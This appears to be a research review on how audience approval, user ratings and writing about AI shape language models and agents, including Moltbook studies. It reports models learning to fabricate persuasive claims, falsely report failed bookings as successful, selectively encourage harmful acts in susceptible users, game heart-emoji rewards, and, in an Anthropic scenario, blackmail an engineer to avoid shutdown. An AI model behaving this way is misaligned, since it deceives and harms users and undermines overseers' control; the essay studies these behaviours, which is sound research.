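Audience capture is a popular term for public figures gradually becoming whatever their most responsive followers reward. Underwood comes close to applying the idea to AI, without using the term. The essay describes agents on Bluesky as performers, and says their operators can't pretend that the accounts are unaware of their human audience. Underwood enjoys the agent void because it stays in its slightly robotic role. Underwood finds agents that post at length about their journey towards consciousness less successful, because they keep stepping out of the role to talk about themselves.

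Underwood attributes these confessional agents to stories such as Pinocchio, which have long presented artificial beings as longing to become human, and to the many creators who want to let their agents develop freely. Both influences would be present before an agent had any readers, so the explanation does not depend on likes. To show audience capture, a researcher would have to find that an agent became more confessional after such posts did well, and that a copy without access to the reactions did not.

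Readers may also disagree about what they want from an agent. Underwood quotes one Bluesky user who compares life among the bots to living on Sesame Street, and another who finds it distasteful when bots pretend to have feelings. A like count records only the favorable reactions, so an agent that followed its likes could post more and more about its feelings even if most of its readers were tired of such posts.

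## Experiments that train language models on audience reactions and commentary

Researchers can measure how audience approval changes a language model by training the model on that approval and comparing its writing before and after. Most of these experiments simulate the audience with other language models, which play readers, customers or voters, because human reactions are slow and expensive to collect.

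El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", and to stick to the source in the other two tasks as well. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

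GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas taken from a collection of character descriptions. The paper's two examples are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

The simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. The model writes two messages about the same source, with some reasoning before each.
2. Each persona comments on both messages and picks one.
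3. The researchers keep the message that most personas picked, along with its reasoning, and discard the other.
4. They train the model to make the kept text more likely.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the personas' comments. A choice shows only which pitch won, while a comment may show which part of it worked. If a is the source, m the winning text and t₁ to t₂₀ the comments, training minimizes

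−log p(m | a) − λ Σ log p(tᵢ | a, both messages)

Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. Neither term measures accuracy, so false claims can spread if they appear in popular messages, as in the earlier example of an agent selecting posts by likes.

### More approval, and often less accuracy

Each trained model competed against its untrained version for the audience's choices, and GPT-4o checked the messages for faults. The table shows the results for text feedback. "Extra wins" is the trained model's share of choices minus 50%, in percentage points.

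| Task and fault | Qwen: extra wins | Qwen: messages with the fault | Llama: extra wins | Llama: messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
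| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 7.5 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.4 | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Faults became more common in nine of the ten cases. El and Zou call this "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success gained by sacrificing good conduct. The most striking figure in their abstract is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. It comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. That increase is too large to be explained by chance in which articles were in the test. But Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it also won more often. The two models' rates were much closer after training, so training may have moved both towards a style the audience liked, which contained more invented figures than Qwen's old style and fewer than Llama's.

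Qwen's sales pitches also complicate the idea of a trade-off between honesty and success. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 57%, but the model gained less than a tenth of a point in sales. However, misrepresentation rose only from about 9 pitches to 15, which chance could easily explain.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen gained 7.8 points in sales with text feedback, and misrepresentation rose by only 6%. Populist language increased again in every case. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the type of fault.

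They also report a strong correlation between success and misconduct in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained. The abstract makes the link look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from Llama's rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

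The disinformation check flagged a message only if it contained a number that was missing from the source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would have missed an invented quotation. The populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which may be inflammatory without being false.

### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou tested whether people shared the simulated customers' preferences by showing 38 people pairs of Llama's sales pitches for 49 products. The raters preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but the same people judged many pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test implies.

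The human test covered one model and one task, and left out Qwen's social media posts, where invented figures increased most. The raters also saw only the pitches, so they could not notice a false claim about a product. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

Real readers may also reward different qualities from simulated ones. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared answers people had posted on three platforms with answers language models wrote for different target levels of engagement. When asked for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the human answers, engagement was associated with emotion and expressive style, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. The study tested models as writers, but models that simulate readers may have the same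 bias towards explicit reasoning. If so, training on a real audience would push a model further towards emotional writing than El and Zou's experiments suggest.

These experiments also differ from a public agent's situation because El and Zou trained the models offline, on a fixed set of simulated reactions. The models never published anything, looked up their own engagement figures or decided what to change. The results apply most directly to developers who train models on audience reactions, and are only indirect evidence about an agent that reads its own likes.

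A public agent would also go through many rounds of feedback. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this with content creators who adapted their documents to a language model's ranking over 20 rounds. The ranking method never changed, but across six subject areas the features it rewarded became a poorer guide to independently judged quality, as Goodhart's law predicts. Other effects varied considerably between subjects.

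### Rewarding persuasion directly

Reinforcement learning can produce far more fabrication than El and Zou found. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing dataset of 1,221 games based on London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence, so another model can check whether its claims have any support. A larger model plays a juror and, after each of three speeches, gives the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward is the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

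Against a stubborn juror, who starts at 10%, Qwen3-8B raised the probability by 37 points before training and 86 points afterwards, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against a juror who started at 50%. An audience that is hard to persuade may therefore lead to more dishonesty. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice, two tasks they had not been trained on.

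Wei, Desai and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to update were among the most effective, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could favour whichever tactics were easiest to find.

The trained prosecutors sometimes made false claims without knowing they were false. As training went on, their fabrications became easier for any given version of the model to spot, but later versions were worse at spotting them. The models also made more mistakes when questioned as prosecutors than when asked about the same claim out of context. An operator therefore can't rely on a persuasive agent to check its own claims. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.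 Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for misconduct worked best.

Models can also make false claims under competition without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied twelve models that exchanged emails in a simulated market. It classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims that the sender could have checked. Models were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one themselves. More capable models did no better or worse. An agent that posts falsehoods may therefore have done so before it had an audience, so a fair test of feedback's effect needs a measurement from before the feedback began.

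### Training on users' ratings

A model rated by the person it is talking to can also learn which people are likely to reward which responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training used ratings of conversations with the latest version of the model.

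In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings when it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

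Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users reward encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background, encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. This won good ratings from both groups, whereas treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one of them. The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the descriptions omitted this.

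An agent's public posts go to all of its readers, but it can tailor each reply to the person it is answering. An agent trained on the reception of its replies could therefore learn to flatter a small group of followers while its posts and most of its replies stayed unremarkable.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even when it made up 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training on ratings, and they didn't change at all for the model that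 targeted 2% of users.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, whose ratings they designed to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if some people rate this way, but not how many people do.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model using the heart emojis that real users attached to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers first trained a model on a million messages to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained a larger model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart.

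In a live test, users sent each version of the model at least a million prompts. A model trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a model trained with none, and tripling that weight raised the gain to 28%. If the ordinary rate was 0.1%, the larger gain is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Training that went too far produced models that kept ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation. This is gaming the reward, because a farewell doesn't improve the answer.

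Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' results, although they write in their introduction that the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and they recommend the smaller weight as a reasonable balance. The heart predictor had learned to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

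The predictor also forecast reception well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. A developer with such a tool can select models for their likely popularity before anyone outside the company has used them, much as OpenAI's user ratings influenced the 2025 update of GPT-4o.

### Lessons stored in memory

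Most operators of public agents can't retrain the model, but their agents can write notes. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a model that receives a critique of its work and decides what to save to a file for later tasks. The model makes larger changes after poor scores. After scoring 0 out of 10 on a review, it wrote guidelines marked "CRITICAL LEARNING", which included "the user WANTS this style". It replaced notes that later feedback contradicted, in one case changing "avoid experimental language" to "embrace lexical anarchy".

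A single bad score can thus produce a lasting rule without changing the model's weights. An agent such as Larry would need this mechanism to drift. But the feedback here was much richer than a like count because it explained what the assessor wanted, and following it was usually right. The example therefore doesn't test the prediction that agents treat random differences as lessons.

### Commentary on AI in the training data

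Articles and jokes about an agent can become training text for future models. The experiment by Tice and colleagues, described earlier, mainly used artificial documents about AI systems, but one comparison concerns text that people had published. For one model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text. This model chose the harmful action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text. On questions from a separate textbook source, the figures were 22% and 40%.

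This result is the study's best evidence that existing writing about AI affects how models behave. But Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read almost nothing about AI may not understand the temptations in the questions, which could explain the result instead. The filter also removed research, news and science fiction together, so the result doesn't show which kind of writing matters.

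The artificial documents closely matched the main test. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated thousands of stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faced a similar choice. In one question, the model has to design its successor and decide whether it should serve its developers' goals or preserve the model's own values. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. All the models then went through the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

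Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each version, and their test of conduct was a simple choice between two written options. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from OpenAI, used a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini, and tested it in more realistic situations. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

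On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In the chat tests, the two copies trained on documents about AI generally scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misconduct of either kind may have made the issue more salient. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores were similar. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result may not carry over to a finished product.

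Anthropic found a wider effect with documents about the character its model plays. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examine why Claude would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended values, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

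The two companies' experiments differed in many ways, including the models, the documents and the later training. One plausible reason the results differed is that Anthropic's documents explained the values of a particular character, while OpenAI's described choices by various fictional systems. If that is right, public commentary about a named agent could affect its successors more than general writing about AI does. But Anthropic wrote its documents for this purpose, and real commentary would be less consistent and probably make up a much smaller share of the training text.

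Later training can easily override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trade routes. One model, with about 110 billion weights, first read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, 164 of the examples (2%) chose profit over the charter. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed it when asked.

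A few rewarded examples may therefore outweigh a large body of text about how a model should behave. An agent's description of its own persona would also be poor evidence that it had not drifted. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented gaming in training as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to game from misbehaving in other ways, but it did not.

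The forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. The results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues support this view. Anthropic's results suggest that well-chosen documents can still matter where later training leaves gaps.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained language models on agents' own posts from Moltbook. The more the training changed a model, the less truthful its answers became on a standard test. Training on the same amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness to a similar extent, so the decline seems to come from social media writing in general rather than from anything particular to agents.

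## Observational studies of agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, lets researchers study AI agents that post in public and receive votes and comments from one another. Models trained on simulated reactions never publish anything, although researchers can control every vote they receive. Two research teams have used Moltbook's records to study whether agents respond to approval, and they reached opposite conclusions.

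### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's karma is supposed to be the total approval it has received, and a leaderboard lists high scorers. People can read the site but are not supposed to post.

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain that an operator installs a file that adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs on a timer. At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing the checklist.

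Spinner and Illingworth write in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* that a human owner claims an agent by posting a verification code on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to an owner as optional.

Accounts of the agents' memory also differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents have no persistent memory across sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory as one of the network's features. Both could be partly right. The instructions call for an agent to store only the time of its last check-in, but an OpenClaw agent has its own memory files, where it may keep notes about Moltbook.

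Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Far fewer ever posted; Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 authors in the 40 days to 9 March. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped more than two days before the period ended.

By spring, a small group wrote most of the posts on Moltbook. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May, and the most active tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts. Meta has since acquired Moltbook, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026).

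### MoltNet's evidence of a response

*MoltNet* merges ten public datasets that cover Moltbook from 27 January to 28 February. They contain 148,335 agents, just over a million posts and about 3.2 million comments. For each agent, the researchers found the post with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) and compared the agent's behaviour before and after it.

The researchers first looked at how much agents posted, counting an agent as more active after a reward if it published more than half of its posts after its best-received one. They ranked about 45,000 agents by karma and averaged this share among neighbours in the ranking. It fell from about 60% for the most popular agents to about 35% at the midpoint, where agents had a karma of 5. Below the midpoint, the figures were too erratic to show a trend.

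*MoltNet* concludes that agents "respond strongly to social rewards", but only the more popular agents met its threshold of one half. Agents near the midpoint published most of their posts before their peak.

The threshold is also harder to reach for an agent with few posts. If votes had no effect and an agent's best-received post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the average share published after it would be (n − 1)/2n. This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and nearly 50% for one with hundreds. The 35% near the midpoint is therefore about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts, and is not evidence that rewards discouraged them. Only the 60% among popular agents needs an explanation, because it is above what chance would produce for any number of posts.

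The researchers then measured how closely each agent's posts matched its profile description, which they treated as its persona. They used a program to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The analysis covered 9,214 agents with a description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts. Similarity fell for 71.0% of the agents after their best-received post, and the mean dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. Falls were especially common among agents whose best post had scored highest.

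### Net Progress and the shuffled votes

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents' posts become more like the ones their audience rewarded. Their data run from the launch to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group, they picked out the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, then averaged the vectors of each set. They measured how far the agent's next ten posts had moved relative to both averages:

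Δtop = d(next, top) − d(current, top)

Δbot = d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)

Net Progress = Δbot − Δtop

Here d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Net Progress is positive if the agent moves towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones.

For example, suppose the agent that writes about birds and local history has ten current posts, five on each subject, where (1, 0) represents a post about birds and (0, 1) a post about history. The three most popular posts are all about birds, and the three least popular are all about history. Eight of the agent's next ten posts are about birds.

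| Distance to | Current ten posts | Next ten posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts (birds) | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Unpopular posts (history) | 0.29 | 0.76 | +0.47 |

Net Progress is 0.47 − (−0.26) = 0.73. It would have been 0 if the agent had kept to five posts on each subject, and −0.73 if it had written eight about history.

The agent could score 0.73 without having learned from its votes. It might have turned to birds because the spring migration had started, and the bird posts might have been popular by luck. Li, Li and Zhou therefore shuffled the scores among the ten posts and calculated Net Progress again. Shuffling keeps the texts in the same order, so the turn to birds remains, but the scores no longer belong to the posts that earned them. History is then as likely as birds to count as the popular subject, so positive and negative results balance out. The spread of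 the shuffled results shows how large Net Progress can be by chance.

The values from the real scores clustered around zero and had almost the same distribution as those from the shuffled scores. If agents had learned from their votes, the real scores would have produced higher values than the shuffled ones. Comparing sequences of words instead of meanings gave the same result.

They found no lasting effect of conversation either. When an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no more like that post than its previous 20 had been. *MoltNet* does report an association within threads, where 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. The findings are compatible, because a hostile post in an agent's context could provoke a hostile reply without affecting anything the agent writes later.

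### Why the studies disagree

| | *MoltNet* | Li, Li and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of data | 28 February | 8 February |
| Posts an agent needed | 3 | 20 |
| Compared the agent's posts with | Its profile description | Its own popular and unpopular posts |
| Check against chance | None for drift | Shuffled scores |
| Result | Posts moved away from the profile | No movement towards popular posts |

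Both results could be true, because an agent can abandon its persona without moving towards anything its audience liked. If the bird agent's post about owls is popular and it then writes only about software, its posts have moved away from both its persona and what was popular. *The Moltbook Files* lists as a known risk that agents "shift content toward upvoted patterns". *MoltNet*, which it cites in the same sentence for drift from assigned roles, did not measure that shift.

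*MoltNet* also can't show that the reward caused the drift, because similarity to the profile fell over time even when measured without regard to votes. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of all their posts and comments to date dropped from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. New agents often begin by introducing themselves. Li, Ma and colleagues put 15.7% of early posts in a category of greetings and similar rituals, such as "Just hatched". An introduction resembles a profile, so an agent's earliest posts may match its profile best whichever post later becomes most popular. Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post would show how much of the fall is unrelated to votes.

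Most posts had little to do with the agents' profiles. *MoltNet* set a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired profiles and texts exceeded, and only 5.83% of the agents' posts exceeded it.

Automated token posts might account for much of the measured drift. Agents on Moltbook traded a token called mbc-20 by posting short pieces of code, and these posts made up 57.2% of all posts in *MoltNet*'s data. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, or 96% of that day's posts. *MoltNet* selects agents for its drift analysis by profile length, number of posts and the score of their best post. These criteria do not exclude token posts, although a separate analysis of community norms excludes communities devoted to tokens.

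Token posts could account for the whole decline that *MoltNet* reports. If an agent's ordinary posts stayed at a similarity of 0.345 and its token posts scored 0.05, its average would fall to about 0.256 if 30% of its posts after the peak were token posts. It is unknown how many of the 9,214 agents made token posts, but the analysis could easily be repeated without them. Li, Li and Zhou's data end the day before the flood and exclude any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation.

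A change to Moltbook's instructions complicates the finding about how much agents post. On 5 February, the checklist began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of about every four hours. An agent whose best post came before that date could post far more afterwards without having noticed the post's success. Agents' best posts probably tended to come early, because later posts got less attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the change, as the number of posts rose sharply.

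### Limits of the null result

Li, Li and Zhou's test required at least two groups of ten posts from an agent, but the average author in their data wrote 7.5. Their result therefore applies to unusually active accounts, some of which may have been simple scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, which is too fast for a language model to read and compose a reply. A script that publishes prepared text can't learn from votes, so its lack of response isn't evidence about how language models respond.

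Some learning could also have been hidden if agents' posts tended to get fewer votes over time. The popular posts in a group of ten would then mostly be the older ones. Because an agent's next posts usually resemble its most recent ones, the agent would seem to move towards unpopular content. This would push Net Progress below zero and could cancel out a small positive effect. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because the real scores still depend on a post's age.

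Finally, the researchers judged the outcome by how closely two distributions overlapped. This method would reveal a strong tendency across many agents but could miss a weak one, or a small minority that learned quickly. Their phrase "profound inertia" fairly describes the average active account on Moltbook in its first two weeks, but it is too strong as a general claim about what agents can do.

### How much the votes could have taught

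Most agents received very little feedback. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Posts received only 19,340 downvotes in total, compared with 3.2 million upvotes. Li, Ma and colleagues cite research in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

Tests such as Net Progress are weaker when votes are scarce. If about five of every ten posts by an agent have no upvotes, those posts tie for least popular, and choosing the bottom three is arbitrary. This problem was probably milder in Li, Li and Zhou's data, which predate the token flood. In their data, 81% of posts had comments, compared with 40.4% in the larger crawl.

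The shortage is partly due to the checklist, which included commenting as a step, while upvoting was only a suggestion in another file until a redesign in about March. Comments were therefore plentiful but often empty. Half of the posts that received comments got the first within 55 seconds, and a program that classifies arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the pairs of messages it compared. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and found that upvotes did not rise in proportion to the size of a discussion, as they do on networks used by people.

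Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook do not indicate a post's quality. They found almost no correlation between a post's upvotes and its length (0.063) or whether it contained a link (0.018). But length and links are crude measures of quality, so votes could still reflect aspects of quality that they miss.

### Whether agents saw their scores

Both *MoltNet* and the study by Li, Li and Zhou use public records of what agents posted and what score each post received. These records do not show what entered an agent's context, so neither study establishes that any agent knew its scores.

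The history of the checklist suggests that many agents did not check for replies to their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found no step telling agents to do this until a redesign, which they date to about 1 March. The new checklist starts from a summary page and makes responding to activity on the agent's own posts the top priority. The copy of the instructions hosted by Implexa, in which every check-in returns the agent's karma and new comments, probably follows this version. The data in both studies end before the redesign.

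Some agents could have seen their reception earlier. Spinner and Illingworth describe a status request that Moltbook recommended for learning about replies, and an operator could always tell an agent to look up its scores. But 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, which suggests they weren't routinely reading the responses.

Agents therefore did not see their votes, or saw them only occasionally, while both studies were collecting data, and seeing them is one of the conditions for reactivity. If they did not see their votes, Li, Li and Zhou's result is expected, and something else must have caused the drift reported in *MoltNet*.

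Data from after the redesign would make a better test, but little has been published. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of it. Agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they started, down from 13.1% before, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. They split the data at 5 March, when the Internet Archive first captured the new checklist. If the redesign happened on 1 March, several of the "before" days came after it, and the comparison understates any effect.

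Agents responded much more visibly to other changes in the instructions. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what an agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. A week later, it banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, and such posts there fell by 83%. Other things changed in the same weeks, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. Any study of how votes affect agents still has to account for instruction changes that shifted behaviour this much within days.

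### Requests for upvotes and doubtful karma

Some posts openly asked for votes. Li, Ma and colleagues quote one that begins "URGENT: upvote this", in which the agent promises to use fees from a token to find its owner a girlfriend. They labelled one of the 150 topics in their analysis as agents discussing sentience "to Seek Karma Reinforcement". That label is their interpretation of keywords and sample posts. They did not test whether those agents had earned karma this way before or wrote differently when they could not earn it.

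The best-known example is a post by an account called SelfOrigin. The account predicted that the post would reach the top of the site, apologized for tricking agents into upvoting it and congratulated them on taking part in an experiment. The post had 26,729 upvotes when Spinner and Illingworth recorded it. They think it worked because agents readily engage with confident, direct claims. This is plausible, but the votes may not have come from readers. Spinner and Illingworth's monitoring agent found posts on Moltbook describing a flaw in the voting system, of a kind that can let one account vote repeatedly by sending many requests at once.

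An account called Shellraiser collected 316,416 upvotes on a post in which it declared itself king. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* points out that the site did not have that many agents and infers that the account's owner had found a way to create karma. A cryptocurrency named after the account was already trading, so somebody had a financial reason to do this. If so, a person gamed the score, and the episode is not evidence of what an agent does when it sees one.

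Records of karma also conflict. The highest total in *MoltNet* is 14,626,611. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only about 4 million upvotes on all posts and comments in their crawl, and the highest karma they found was 235,000, for an agent with four posts. They suspect that karma like this came from outside the normal voting process. In their data, karma had almost no correlation with activity (0.050) or followers (0.001).

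Ting and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and interpreted karma as a sign of trust between agents. Their sample had only 3,050 posts, and a correlation could also arise because the site makes agents with high karma more visible. The dispute over karma matters for *MoltNet*, whose claim that popular agents responded more strongly depends on ranking agents by karma. If some karma totals are artificial, the top of that ranking includes agents that few others had upvoted.

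### People behind the agents

Anyone with an agent's API key, the password software uses to access the account, could post as that agent. Ning Li cites an analysis of the first three days which concluded that nobody could reliably tell human writing from AI writing on the site. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that some led to people's marketing accounts and others showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

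Cha and Kim say that they could not verify that all the accounts in their data were non-human. Accounts run by people affect the evidence on both sides of the dispute. A person who notices that a post did well may write more like it, which would look like an agent learning from votes. If someone uses an account only to advertise a token, they will ignore the votes, and the account will look like an agent that doesn't respond to them.

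Operators can also react to an agent's reception without writing its posts. Spinner built the monitoring agent to publish summaries of what others were discussing, and was disappointed when no other agents engaged with it. Spinner then let it upvote posts and began planning to use several fake accounts, before deciding that this had gone too far.

Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known accounts, seems to have picked up a lasting interest in the Islamic concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from an agent whose owner used it for prayer reminders. Eudaemon_0 then mentioned the concept constantly. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a messaging program written by Eudaemon_0's owner kept the other agent's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's instructions. If that is right, the case fits the idea that lasting change requires storage. However, the change came from a conversation, and there is no sign that votes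 played a part.

### Which posts drew attention

Posts about consciousness helped make Moltbook famous, so they are an obvious place to look for agents adopting a persona that their audience rewards. Li, Ma and colleagues found that reflections on consciousness and identity were already the most common theme about a week after the launch, at 31% of the English-language posts they analysed. This timing suggests that the theme came from the agents' training or their owners, although attention could have reinforced it.

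Cha and Kim's data from April and May suggest that claims of a shared AI identity drew little extra attention. They used a language model to find posts written on behalf of AI agents as a group that made claims about their situation, rights or treatment. Posts about outside events, such as court rulings or security breaches, drew 27% to 60% more comments than other posts. Making a strong claim about AI agents did not increase comments further. A second model confirmed only 38% of the strong claims in a sample, so the category is imprecise.

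Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the analysis made any of these claims, and two of them wrote 44% of the total. An average over all posts can therefore make the habits of a few accounts look like a tendency of agents generally. Following each agent separately, as both *MoltNet* and Li, Li and Zhou did, reduces this risk.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network for AI agents, modelled on X. Its operators gave every agent a memory of its own posts and actions, a condition for lasting change that Chirper.ai meets more clearly than Moltbook does. Agents could like or dislike posts, reply, follow others and search for trending topics. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024.

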